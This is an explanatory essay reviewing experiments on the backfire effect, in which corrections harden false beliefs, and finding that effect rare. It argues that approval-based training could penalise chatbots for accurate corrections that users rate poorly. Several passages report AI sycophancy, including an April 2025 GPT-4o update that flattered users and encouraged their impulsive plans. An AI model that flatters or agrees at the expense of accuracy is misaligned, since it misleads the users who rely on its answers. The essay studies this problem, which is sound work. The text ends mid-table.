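# The rarity of the backfire effect, and why people mark down messages that still change their minds

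## Two separate outcomes: what people believe and how they rate the message

The backfire effect is the claim that correcting a person's false belief makes the person hold it more strongly. Psychologists and political scientists have argued about it for years, and large experiments since 2016 have rarely found it. However, people do rate messages that contradict them as weaker, less fair and less pleasant than messages that agree with them, even when the contradicting messages have changed their minds. Companies now train AI chatbots partly on the answers people approve of, so a chatbot may get lower ratings for correcting a user even when the correction helps.

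In a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Coppock (2019) separates the two outcomes with a thought experiment. At Thanksgiving dinner, an uncle argues for Donald Trump's wall along the Mexican border, citing half-remembered television statistics about crime among immigrants. His listener is a progressive who gets the news from public radio. Coppock imagines the dinner with and without the uncle, and each time asks the listener the same three questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 100. With the uncle there, support for the wall is 1 instead of 2, support for more spending on other kinds of border security is 25 instead of 20, and liking for the uncle is 8 instead of 90.

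The listener's affection for the uncle falls by 82 points, but support for border security rises by five because some of what he said about threats persuaded the listener. Support for the wall itself drops by one point. Coppock does count that drop as a backfire, and attributes it to a group cue, a message about who supports a policy rather than a reason to support it. The uncle has just vividly reminded the listener what sort of people want the wall. The numbers are invented and aren't evidence about real conversations, but they illustrate how one conversation can badly damage the speaker's standing, gain support on one question and lose a little on another.

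### Terms

A correction is a message stating that something a person believes, or has just read, is false. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) gives fact-checks and corrected news stories as everyday examples. A chatbot also issues a correction when it tells a user, "No, that drug does interact with alcohol." The uncle mostly offers an opposing argument, which is looser than a correction, and research on backfire covers both.

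A belief is what a person takes to be true about a matter of fact, while an attitude is how far they favour or oppose something, such as a policy. The two can move by different amounts, as *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) found in an experiment on the death penalty. Participants read two summaries of made-up research on whether executions deter crime. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how certain they were that the penalty reduces crime and how far they were for or against it. Replacing two summaries of evidence against deterrence with two of evidence for it shifted the belief by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the penalty. It shifted the attitude by about 0.7 of a point among supporters but only 0.2 among opponents. Perhaps many opponents object to executions for reasons that have little to do with crime rates,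 in which case they could accept the evidence and still oppose the penalty as much as before.

In the discussion *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist Diana Mutz similarly argues that experimenters should check whether people believe the information they receive, regardless of whether it changes their opinions. Coppock's dinner example doesn't check what the listener now believes about crime. Two of its questions are about attitudes and one is about the uncle.

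The treatment effect of a message is the difference between a person's answer after the message and the answer the same person would have given without it. Coppock can subtract 20 from 25 only because he uses a thought experiment in which both answers are known. In real life, researchers can observe only one of the two answers for each person, so they decide at random who gets the message and compare the average answers of the two groups.

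The backfire effect occurs when a correction or opposing argument leaves a person further from its conclusion than no message would have. Coppock uses "backlash" and "backfire" interchangeably. Some writers use the term only for factual beliefs. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, for instance, describes people who become more entrenched in a misconception after corrective information. The border wall example fits the broader sense, which also includes attitudes.

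A message rating is a person's judgement of the message or its source, whether the question is about quality, fairness, trust, satisfaction or liking. The uncle's 8 out of 100 is an example.

Belief harm is the outcome that matters most for the argument about AI, and it is easy to confuse with backfire. A message does belief harm when it leaves a person with less accurate beliefs than they would have had without it. A sound correction that backfires does belief harm, and so does a falsehood that persuades, although nothing has backfired in the second case. Coppock warns that people take in false information much as they take in any other kind. If the uncle's crime statistics were wrong and the listener went home half-believing them, his argument did belief harm through ordinary persuasion.

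### What it can mean to "reject" a message

Coppock complains that authors write that people "reject" evidence when they mean that people dislike it. The word covers at least three outcomes. People may dislike the message and rate it poorly, they may be unmoved by it, so that the treatment effect is close to zero, or they may change their minds in the opposite direction, which is a backfire. Someone who calls an argument rubbish has reported the first outcome. To detect the other two, a researcher has to ask people what they believe about the issue, and preferably ask a group that never heard the argument too.

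At the dinner, the listener dislikes the uncle but moves towards his case on border security and away from it on the wall. Anyone who recorded only the dislike would guess wrong about border security. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a later draft of the book, Coppock (2021) suspects that whole theories of opinion have made this mistake, taking people's feelings about a message for its effect on their views.

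That diagnosis may be too simple. Much of the case for backfire relied on motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one would like to reach, which need not cause backfire. In the exchange with Coppock and colleagues, Andrew Little, who builds formal models of motivated reasoning, says that it will often weaken the effect of information but that it is hard to produce backfire in the models. James Druckman adds that Coppock's experiments show an absence of backfire but cannot show that nobody engages in motivated reasoning. People can therefore resist evidence by changing their beliefs less than it warrants, without moving in the opposite direction.

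### How chatbots learn from approval

Developers usually build a chatbot in three stages, according to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). They first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it on instructions paired with good responses. In the last stage they use people's preferences between answers for approval training, which means training an AI model to produce answers that people rate highly or prefer in comparisons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because people cannot score every answer by hand, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict from a sample of human ratings or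 choices how much people will approve of an answer. Approval is seldom the only criterion, and OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness and safety alongside whether users like the answer. Still, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training on outputs that people rate positively is the principal approach to fine-tuning, and positive feedback is a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour.

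Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. A chatbot that agrees with a user who is right is not being sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal, and OpenAI thought this had probably made the sycophancy worse. The small group of users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it.

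### The argument, and what each step needs

A chatbot trained only on how people rate its messages, and not on whether those messages change what they believe, might learn to avoid subjects such as the border.

1. Corrections and opposing arguments rarely backfire.
2. People still rate messages that disagree with them lower, even when the messages are just as good.
3. Approval training makes a model likelier to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly.
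4. Approval training can therefore punish a model for disagreement that did the listener's beliefs no harm.

Testing the claim about backfire requires experiments that assign messages at random, keep a group that gets none, and include plenty of people who hold the view under attack, since the theories expect backfire among them. Guess and Coppock ran three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no backfire. They also report that Wood and Porter found it in one of 36 versions of an early backfire experiment. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that some members of a group may have moved away from a message even when the group moved towards it on average, so "rarely" describes groups better than individuals. They also allow that evidence might drive people apart where opponents routinely insult each other. In the discussion of Coppock's book, John Sides similarly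 asks how often political arguments outside surveys arrive without a group cue. The uncle's argument certainly came with one, but a chatbot's correction of a date or a dosage probably doesn't. Step 1 is therefore safer for much of what chatbots are asked than for political arguments at dinner.

A low rating is not enough for step 2, because a disagreeing answer may also be curt, muddled or wrong and deserve the low rating. The evidence has to isolate the disagreement penalty, the drop in an answer's rating caused by its disagreeing with the rater, with its quality held fixed. Researchers can do this by showing the same message to people on both sides of a question, or by writing pairs of answers that differ only in whether they agree with the rater. This is hard to arrange in experiments with live chatbots. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people one of four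 versions of the same AI model, and the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement scored lowest for respect and satisfaction. But its instructions also told it to point out flaws in the user's reasoning, while others asked for support and validation, so manner may account for part of the gap. Extra agreement does not always raise ratings, either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants found an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

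The training step depends on three claims. OpenAI has said that developers use approval as a signal. The other two claims, that ratings lean towards agreement and that training turns this lean into behaviour, still need to be shown. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a mechanism for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of approval training. If raters favour answers that go along with a user's premise, a reward model can learn the rule that agreement is good, and further training then amplifies it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the lean in three collections of human choices and found it weak, and often largest where agreeing was appropriate. Yang and colleagues tracked three openly documented models through their training and found that they were, on average, about as sycophantic before the preference stage as at the end. Both findings are compatible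 with Step 3 if it claims only that training pushes models towards agreement, but they would count against it as an explanation of where sycophancy first comes from.

Step 4 requires the most evidence. Testing it means measuring both ratings and beliefs for the same answers, comparing those beliefs with the beliefs of people who got no answer, and using questions where the truth is known. The truth must be known because an answer can harm beliefs without backfiring. If a chatbot wrongly contradicts a user who was right, it may well persuade them, and in that case a thumbs-down is reasonable and training should take it into account.

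No experiment here meets all these conditions. Naveed and Fain measured both ratings and opinions in 200 people who discussed three policy questions, and detected no difference between the four versions of the AI in how often people changed their opinions. But everyone in the study talked to an AI, and answers to a question such as whether a four-day week should become standard can't be scored for accuracy. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were also more likely to end up less confident than those who talked to the ordinary model. Whether that is good depends on whether their confidence was justified. Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group with no chatbot among their 1,500 participants, and some of their tasks had correct answers. On those tasks, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate. But that chatbot already leaned towards whatever the user was inclined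 to do, and they did not test one instructed to disagree.

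## The first backfire findings and the attempts to repeat them

In the early 2010s, many researchers and fact-checkers feared that corrections would strengthen false beliefs. Guess and Coppock trace the idea to a 1944 book by Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, who mentioned in passing "several boomerangs" among people who resented a political message and moved the other way. But much of the later alarm came from a single paper about a few hundred students at one American university.

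### Iraq, tax cuts and stem cells

In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler asked whether news reports can correct false political beliefs, such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. Earlier experimenters had mostly told people the facts directly. Nyhan and Reifler thought people rarely see corrections presented that way. Readers usually find them in news stories that also quote the politician who made the claim, so the two researchers wrote mock news stories that contained corrections.

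In autumn 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest read what looked like an Associated Press report of a speech in which President George W. Bush, on the campaign trail, defended the Iraq war by saying there had been a real risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, also read a passage about the Duelfer Report, in which the CIA concluded that Iraq had neither stockpiles nor an active weapons programme at the time of the invasion. All the students then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that Iraq had had the weapons and the programme, but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed the weapons right before American troops arrived. Nyhan and Reifler suspected that fear after the attacks of 11 September 2001 might be sustaining this belief, so they had half of the students write about their own death first, but the exercise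 made no detectable difference.

On average, the correction made no detectable difference either. But Nyhan and Reifler expected its effect to depend on the reader's politics, so they fitted this equation:

belief = b₀ + b₁ × correction + b₂ × ideology + b₃ × correction × ideology + b₄ × political knowledge

Correction is 1 for students who read the extra passage and 0 for the others. Ideology runs from −3 for very liberal to 3 for very conservative. The effect of the correction on a student is therefore b₁ + b₃ × ideology, where b₁ was estimated at 0.240 and b₃ at 0.359. By these estimates, the correction lowered a very liberal student's belief by about 0.8 points and raised a very conservative student's by about 1.3 points. The raw percentages show the same pattern. Among the 33 students to the right of centre, 32% of those who read only the speech agreed with the statement about the weapons,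 compared with 64% of those who also read the correction. Among the other 97 students, the figures were 22% and 13%.

Nyhan and Reifler attribute the backfire to counterarguing. People who read an unwelcome fact search for objections to it, and if they search hard enough, they can end up with more reasons for their old belief than they had before. Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust of the media could explain the result, because a reader who distrusts a news report should ignore it. Their reasoning seems incomplete, because a reader who thinks the press lies about Iraq has some reason to believe the opposite of what it prints, even without counterarguments.

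In spring 2006, they gave 197 students at the same university three more articles, each labeled as coming from either the *New York Times* or FoxNews.com. The label made no detectable difference. This time, the correction about Iraq made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. But the correction of Bush's claim that his tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired. Among the 60 conservatives, 67% of those who read it agreed with the claim, compared with 36% of those who didn't. It barely changed agreement among everyone else. The third article, which tested liberals, quoted the Democratic candidates John Kerry and John Edwards speaking as though Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only limited federal funding for it. The correction reduced this belief among centrists and conservatives. It had no clear effect on liberals, but it didn't backfire among them. They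 also mention in a footnote an experiment on Michael Moore's claim that the United States fought in Afghanistan for a gas pipeline, which produced no significant results.

Two of the five experiments therefore produced backfire, one on Iraq and one on tax cuts. Later summaries sometimes get this wrong. Guess and Coppock name stem cell funding instead of tax cuts. In their review *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) write that the 2006 Iraq experiment found backfire among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. Nyhan and Reifler reported no significant effect for that group, which had eight students, although the estimate was in the direction of backfire. They admitted that the analysis "pushes the data to the limit".

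The 2005 result also depends on very few people. On their podcast *Normal Curves*, the statistics professors Kristin Sainani and Regina Nuzzo describe a reanalysis of the original data, which Nyhan had posted online. Sainani got the same regression estimates but found that the study had only four very conservative students, all of whom happened to be in the group without the correction. The rise of 1.3 points is therefore an extrapolation, since no very conservative student read the correction. The result came mostly from ten students who called themselves conservative. The five who read the correction averaged 4.2 on the belief scale, and the five who didn't averaged 2.8. In groups that small, the five who read it could easily have believed more firmly in the weapons beforehand.

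Nyhan and Reifler offered several reasons why the Iraq result might have reversed within a few months. The Bush administration had begun to play down the weapons as a reason for the war, and conservatives may have followed. National polls also showed fewer conservatives naming Iraq as the most important issue. But the wording of the study had changed too. The 2005 statement included the clause about Saddam hiding or destroying the weapons, and the 2005 correction mentioned that he had decided in the 1990s to destroy stockpiles of chemical weapons. A student who had just read this might well agree more with a statement that he had destroyed them, even while accepting that the troops found none. The 2006 versions left out both the clause and the detail about the stockpiles. This difference makes the Iraq result, the more famous of the two findings, look less like a hardened belief. But it can't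 fully explain that result, since liberals read the same passage in 2005 without moving the same way, and it doesn't explain the tax-cut result at all.

### How the finding outgrew the evidence

In November 2016, the journalism institute Poynter (2016) counted 462 citations of the 2010 paper on Google Scholar. By the time of Sainani and Nuzzo's podcast, the count had passed 4,000. Most of those citations therefore came after the first large failure to repeat the finding, although some of the later ones must be critical.

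In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) objects to how people used his work. He recalls an ABC News summary in which people either ignore contrary facts or twist them. He rejects the common readings of the 2010 paper that all corrections do harm and that backfire is the main reason false beliefs survive. Based on later evidence, he considers backfire "extremely rare in practice".

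False beliefs still persist. In a 2015 poll that Nyhan cites, 42% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. He argues that such beliefs last because corrections wear off or fail to reach the people who need them, or because politicians and media keep repeating the false claim. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more people accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read an article from an untrustworthy website that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check.

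The persistence of a false belief is therefore weak evidence of backfire on its own. Someone who accepts a correction in April but returns to the false belief by the following year holds the same belief as someone who never saw the correction.

### Fifty-two issues

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter were in graduate school when the 2010 paper came out. They told Poynter that they had designed their own study expecting to find backfire, among liberals on some issues and conservatives on others. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing divisive issues on which the theory predicts backfire. They report in the final version of the paper that no correction caused backfire.

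Wood and Porter looked for the backfire effect where it seemed likely to appear, running experiments during the presidential primaries with some of the most controversial politicians and statements of the moment. Many of the corrections addressed what a politician had implied rather than literally said, because Wood and Porter thought the politician's supporters would resent those corrections most. One of the statements was Hillary Clinton's remark about an "epidemic of gun violence", which Wood considered misleading because gun violence had fallen by half over 20 years. Critics objected to that example because Clinton had not stated anything false. Wood said that they had also tested corrections of literal claims and that people responded just as well to those.

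The one backfire in 36 that Guess and Coppock mention comes from an earlier version of the study, with 8,100 people, that Wood and Porter presented at a conference in the summer of 2016. It again concerned Iraq's weapons. Wood called the question that produced it convoluted, and the backfire disappeared when he and Porter asked about the weapons more simply.

Wood and Porter gave Poynter different explanations for this. Porter suggested that the Iraq war might have been a singular event, with strong feelings that lasted for years under a very partisan administration. Wood suspected the question was the cause. He thought a simpler one, put to a more typical group than undergraduates, might have shown no backfire even in the original study. The result with the reworded question favours Wood's explanation. If people had hardened their belief because the war was so divisive, a plainer question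 about the same belief should have shown it too. Nyhan and Reifler also found backfire with the long statement they used in 2005 but not with the shorter one they used in 2006.

However, Wood said that people adopted a correction most readily when it contradicted the other side. People whose own side was contradicted usually moved towards the facts too, but less far. Wood and Porter also found no difference in policy preferences between people who had read corrections and people who hadn't. Their study can therefore count as evidence that corrections inform people, but not that they change which policies people support.

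### Guns and the minimum wage

Step 1 of the argument covers opposing arguments as well as corrections. Guess and Coppock tested opposing arguments in experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. The Iraq experiments relied on ideology as a guide to people's views, but Guess and Coppock had the advantage of an earlier survey that asked for those views directly, so they could sort people into supporters and opponents of the policy itself.

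The gun-control experiment took place soon after a gunman killed dozens of people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, in June 2016. Within ten days of the shooting, the survey firm GfK had asked a nationally representative sample whether they supported stricter gun laws. Shortly afterwards, 2,122 people took part in the experiment. They were randomly assigned to see graphs suggesting that gun control reduces deaths and assaults, graphs suggesting that it doesn't, or no graphs. The graphs came from an invented academic article by "Kramer and Perry".

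Guess and Coppock then asked again whether people supported stricter gun laws. Among opponents, the evidence for gun control raised support by about two percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Among supporters, the evidence against gun control lowered support by about seven points. This was the only clear effect on the question, and it occurred even though supporters presumably disliked the evidence and a massacre had happened days earlier.

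This result is limited because 93% of supporters who saw no graphs said yes to stricter laws, which left little room for a backfire to raise the figure. Guess and Coppock also had not planned this analysis. Their planned measure was a scale combining four questions about specific gun policies, with more room for movement in both directions. On that scale, the evidence against gun control moved supporters by 0.04 in the direction of backfire, with a standard error of 0.06. Supporters and opponents who saw no graphs were about 1.3 apart on the same scale. None of the graphs had a clear effect on the scale for either side, perhaps because weeks of national argument had already fixed people's views. The experiment found no sign of backfire, but it was a weak test of the theory because the graphs hardly moved anyone.

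The minimum-wage experiment is a harder test, because its messages persuaded people. Guess and Coppock recruited 1,169 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Most watched two videos arguing for or against raising the minimum wage. The speakers in favour were John Green, a popular video blogger, and Robert Reich, a former US secretary of labor. Those against were an actor and the economist Antony Davies. A group of 93 instead watched videos about dull details of state wage law. Everyone then said what the federal minimum wage should be, from $0 to $25, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they favoured raising it from $7.25.

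Guess and Coppock's main estimates compare people who saw two videos from one side with people who saw one video from each side. A test of backfire needs a comparison with people who got no argument. Subtracting their estimate for the group that saw the dull videos gives that comparison, and the table shows both.

| Who watched what | Preferred wage, compared with one video from each side | Preferred wage, compared with dull videos | Support for a rise (1 to 7), compared with one video from each side | Support for a rise, compared with dull videos |
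|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents, two videos for a rise | +$0.60 | +$1.20 | +0.77 | +0.43 |
| Opponents, two videos against | −$0.70 | −$0.10 | −0.13 | −0.47 |
| Supporters, two videos for a rise | +$1.40 | +$1.89 | +0.35 | +0.28 |
| Supporters, two videos against | −$1.70 | −$1.21 | −0.48 | −0.55 |

Backfire would appear as a negative number for opponents who watched the case for a rise, or a positive one for supporters who watched the case against. Neither appears on either question, in any comparison. Those opponents wanted a minimum wage about $1.20 higher than opponents who had heard no argument, and those supporters wanted one about $1.21 lower than supporters who had heard none. Individual estimates are uncertain, particularly those that rely on the small group shown the dull videos. The dollar amounts may also partly reflect figures people had just heard in the videos, which is why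 Guess and Coppock included the seven-point question.

Across these experiments and the one on the death penalty, 23 of the 24 plotted estimates were in the direction of the message. They calculate that chance would almost never produce this result. The calculation somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the same people answered more than one question and so the 24 estimates are not independent, but the consistency is still striking.

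In 2019, Guess and Coppock apologised for a coding error in the standard deviations of their gun-control experiment. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight further mistakes, none of which changes a conclusion. They include a participant count that was one too high and a journal table that repeated the dollar estimates where the seven-point estimates belonged.

### Does repeating a myth strengthen it?

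Psychologists have also proposed a kind of backfire that has nothing to do with politics. A correction usually has to repeat the claim it denies. Swire-Thompson and colleagues give the example of "eating apricot seeds does NOT cure cancer", which makes the link between apricot seeds and curing cancer more familiar. People tend to think familiar statements are true, a well-established finding called the illusory truth effect. If readers later remember the link but forget the "not", they could end up believing the myth more than if they had never read the correction.

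This familiarity backfire effect would threaten Step 1 more seriously than the political version because it could affect anyone with an imperfect memory, including someone with no loyalty to defend, such as a user whom a chatbot corrects about a dosage. It also led to advice that science communicators should avoid repeating a myth when correcting it.

The original evidence comes from an experiment by Ian Skurnik, Carolyn Yoon and Norbert Schwarz that never appeared in a journal. They gave people a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts after 30 minutes, and they viewed the vaccine less favorably than people who had not seen the flyer. Only the comparison of attitudes could show a backfire, because people who misremember some myths as facts may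 still believe fewer of them than before.

Researchers cited the experiment for years without being able to check it. Sainani eventually found a draft in an internet archive, and it doesn't support the claim. On a nine-point scale, people who had read the flyer rated the importance of the vaccine at 3 on average, against 4 for those who hadn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Flyer readers rated their likelihood of getting vaccinated slightly higher, at 3.2 against 3.1, which is practically the same. Sainani says a later draft may have existed, but thinks the results are unlikely to have changed enough to support the claim.

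Seemingly better evidence came in 2017, when Sara Pluviano and colleagues reported that a booklet of myths and facts about childhood vaccines had increased false beliefs a week later. Sainani examined the data and found that the 120 students in the published results were split into four groups of exactly 30, even though 14 of the original 134 participants had dropped out before the second survey. She also found that the comparison group had been much less wary of vaccines from the start, a difference so large that random assignment should rarely produce it. If the people who read the booklet were already more worried, their greater worry a week later is little evidence that the booklet backfired.

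Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with the same materials and 380 people in the United Kingdom. They measured beliefs before the corrections, immediately afterwards and a week later. They asked seven questions for each outcome, whereas Pluviano and colleagues had asked one. They also added a group that saw only the myths, labelled as false. If familiarity causes backfire, this group should have been the most likely to show it, because it had no facts to remember. The booklet of myths and facts reduced false beliefs. None of the corrections increased them, either immediately or after a week, compared with the group that got no correction or with people's own earlier answers.

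Earlier experiments had already tried to create conditions in which a myth's familiarity would outweigh its correction. Ecker and colleagues describe one from 2017 in which young and older adults saw each myth three times while it was being corrected. The researchers then waited up to three weeks before testing some of them. Older adults should be especially vulnerable, since ageing weakens memory for details such as "this was false" more than it weakens the sense of having heard something before. Corrections still reduced belief in the myths in every condition.

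Repeating the false claim in a correction may even help. A meta-analysis of ten studies that Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite found no significant difference between corrections that repeated the false claim and those that didn't. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* and *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* each report an eye-tracking experiment in which an explicit reminder of the false claim made the correction work better. One likely reason is that people notice the conflict between the two versions and replace the old one. In the first experiment, the false claim still influenced people's reasoning after the correction, as it usually does.

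### What remains of the case for backfire

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, agree with the large individual studies about the average effect. Nyhan summarises them as showing that corrections moderately improve the accuracy of beliefs, but less so when the subject is real politics. He adds that publication bias may have inflated the estimates, because a correction that worked is easier to publish than one that did nothing. Even a smaller average benefit would not be a backfire, but an average over many people could hide a group whose beliefs become less accurate.

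Swire-Thompson and colleagues list reports of backfire in several groups: Republicans who read about climate change; politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin who read a correction of her claim that Obama's health reform would create "death panels"; attentive right-wing participants in an experiment about politicians misusing public money; and people with doubts about vaccines, where the effect was sometimes on the intention to vaccinate rather than on belief. Almost all these findings come from subgroups, and the subgroup changes from one study to the next. Attempts to repeat them, sometimes with identical questions, have mostly failed. *Processing political misinformation*, a study of support for Donald Trump, likewise found no backfire in either of its two experiments. People believed the false claims less after reading the explanations.

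Defenders also have reasons to think that the large studies missed the effect, one of which is timing. Nyhan and Reifler supposed that people argue back only while an issue matters to them, and they called political misperceptions a "moving target". Among conservatives in their experiments, the correlation between approving of the invasion and believing in the weapons fell from 0.51 in 2005 to 0.36 in 2006, which may mean that the belief was serving less of a political purpose. Wood and Porter asked about Iraq more than a decade after the war began. But they also tested current controversies during an election campaign, and Guess and Coppock tested gun control within weeks of a mass shooting. Guess and Coppock also looked separately at people with extreme attitudes, strong party loyalties or a strong interest in the issue, and found no backfire among them.

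Another reason is the clarity of the evidence. Nyhan and Reifler expected even committed people to give way when the evidence was clear and plentiful enough. A graph of gun deaths or an economist's lecture may be clearer than one paragraph in a news story that also quotes the president. This is a fair objection to generalising from Guess and Coppock's experiments to everyday news, but it is less persuasive against Wood and Porter, who built their study on the 2010 design. Some political scientists have similarly proposed that a small dose of unwelcome information strengthens a view and only a large dose weakens it. When Guess and Coppock checked the main experiment on this idea, the effects of the small doses were too small to distinguish from zero.

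Averages might hide individuals who backfired, so Guess and Coppock used a statistical model to estimate the effect on each participant. They reported that 93% had a positive estimate after seeing evidence in favour of a policy. According to the errata note, ten new runs of the model put the share between 97.7% and 99.6%. These estimates are predictions from people's characteristics, not observations of how the message affected each person, so they could miss a few real backfires.

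Nyhan and Reifler have not tried to defend their finding. They later worked with Wood and Porter on an experiment that corrected a false claim by Trump about crime. The correction made people's beliefs more accurate, whether they supported Trump or Clinton. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook* warned of the backfire effect in 2011, but its 2020 edition advises people who correct misinformation not to hold back for fear of it.

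The large tests of the political version were nearly all American, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to other countries. The British replication by Ecker and colleagues suggests that familiarity is no greater danger there, but vaccines don't divide the parties in Britain the way guns do in the United States. Swire-Thompson and colleagues consider three explanations for the failed replications, which are that backfire is hard to produce in whole groups, that it depends on a very particular person, issue and moment, or that it doesn't exist. The second is the best remaining defence of the backfire effect, but if every failure can mean that the issue had cooled or the evidence was too clear, the theory no longer predicts when the next correction will backfire. The second explanation also largely supports Step 1, since an effect that requires so particular a combination will be rare.

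## How backfire is measured, and how noise can imitate it

An experiment can show that a group of people moved away from a message, but not that any particular person did. This follows from the definition of backfire, and it limits what anyone can claim about how rare backfire is.

### Two answers, of which only one exists

Guess and Coppock define backfire by imagining the different answers that one person could give to the same question at the same moment. Suppose a higher number means more support for a policy. The person has one answer after seeing evidence for the policy, another after seeing evidence against it, and a third after seeing nothing. Each message then has an effect on that person:

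effect of evidence for = answer after evidence for − answer after nothing

effect of evidence against = answer after evidence against − answer after nothing

Evidence for the policy backfires if it makes a person support the policy less than they otherwise would, and evidence against it backfires if it makes them support it more. The same applies to corrections. If a person would rate a false claim at 6 out of 10 without a correction and at 7 with one, the correction has backfired by one point.

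A researcher sees only the 6 or the 7, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Asking the person before and after the correction doesn't solve it, because their answer might have changed without the correction. They may have seen the news in between, or simply thought again.

Researchers therefore compare the average answers of randomly assigned groups. Guess and Coppock did this separately for supporters and opponents of each policy, whom they identified from answers given before the experiment. Using answers given afterwards would have spoiled the comparison, because opponents persuaded by the message would have been counted as supporters.

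### What an average can prove

If a correction raises a group's average belief in a false claim, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out chance, then it backfired for at least some people, because the average effect can't be above zero unless someone's effect is. But a correction can also backfire for some people while lowering the average. If it lowers belief by one point in 90% of people and raises it by one point in the other 10%, the average falls by 0.8 points.

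The average results of the gun-control experiment can't show whether the evidence backfired for some people. Among people who had opposed stricter gun laws in the earlier survey, 19% of those who then saw no graphs said they supported such laws, compared with 22% of those who saw evidence in favour. The evidence may have persuaded 3% of them and put nobody off. Though it's implausible, the evidence could also have produced the same percentages by putting off all of the 19% who would otherwise have said yes and persuading a different 22%.

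Guess and Coppock suspect that this asymmetry helped spread the belief in backfire. Researchers who find an average effect in the wrong direction can announce a discovery, while those who find one in the right direction must concede that backfire might still exist. The first result is easier to publish and remember.

They tried two ways of looking for backfire that an average could hide. One was to compare how widely people's answers were spread, since backfire among opponents should widen the spread. For example, two people at 3 and 7 on a ten-point scale might read an argument for a policy. If the first backfires to 2 and the second rises to 8, the gap between them grows from 4 points to 6. But the gap also grows to 6 if they rise to 4 and 10, without any backfire.

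In the experiments on gun control and the death penalty, the spread of opinions was about the same whatever evidence people saw. In the minimum-wage experiment, preferred wages had a standard deviation of $2.77 among people who watched the dull videos and $4.28 among people who watched one of the pairs of opposing videos, a difference too large to put down to chance. Some of those viewers may have moved away from the view they heard argued, but they had heard a speaker on each side, so it is at least as likely that some were persuaded by one speaker and some by the other.

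The other way was to search for kinds of people who responded unusually. Guess and Coppock estimated the effect on each participant with Bayesian additive regression trees, a machine-learning method that adds together many small decision trees, each of which sorts people by characteristics such as age, party or earlier opinions. The model predicts each participant's answer with and without the message, and the difference between the predictions is the estimated effect. Because the model uses all the characteristics at once, it is less likely to produce a false discovery than testing them one by one.

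After evidence against a policy, 77% of participants had an estimated effect in the direction of the evidence. The other 23% had estimates in the opposite direction, but none of these could be distinguished from zero, so they are not evidence of backfire. The search therefore found no kind of person who reliably backfires, although it could only compare people on characteristics the surveys had recorded. If backfire depended on whether someone had recently quarrelled about guns with a relative, the model would have averaged people who had quarrelled with those who hadn't.

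### How noise produces backfires

Researchers can mistake noise for backfire if they ask each person twice and count how many end up believing the false claim more, instead of comparing averages.

Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief in a false claim by exactly 0.5 points, so nobody backfires. A researcher measures belief before and after, and each measurement contains a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point. For each person,

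observed change = −0.5 + second error − first error

The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 points. A person appears to have moved up when that difference exceeds 0.5 points, which is about 0.35 standard deviations above its average of zero. If the errors are normally distributed, the message would seem to have backfired on about 36% of the group.

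With no correction, the observed change is just the difference between the measurement errors, and 50% of people would appear to have moved up. The correction therefore reduced the share of people who appeared to move up from 50% to 36%. A researcher without a control group would see only the 36% and might well mistake it for backfire.

The size of the illusion depends on how reliable the question is. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the answers that the same people give to the same question on two occasions, when nobody has tried to change their minds in between. If people's true beliefs also have a standard deviation of 1 point, the example gives these figures:

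| Standard deviation of the error | Test-retest reliability | Appear to move up after the correction | Appear to move up with no correction |
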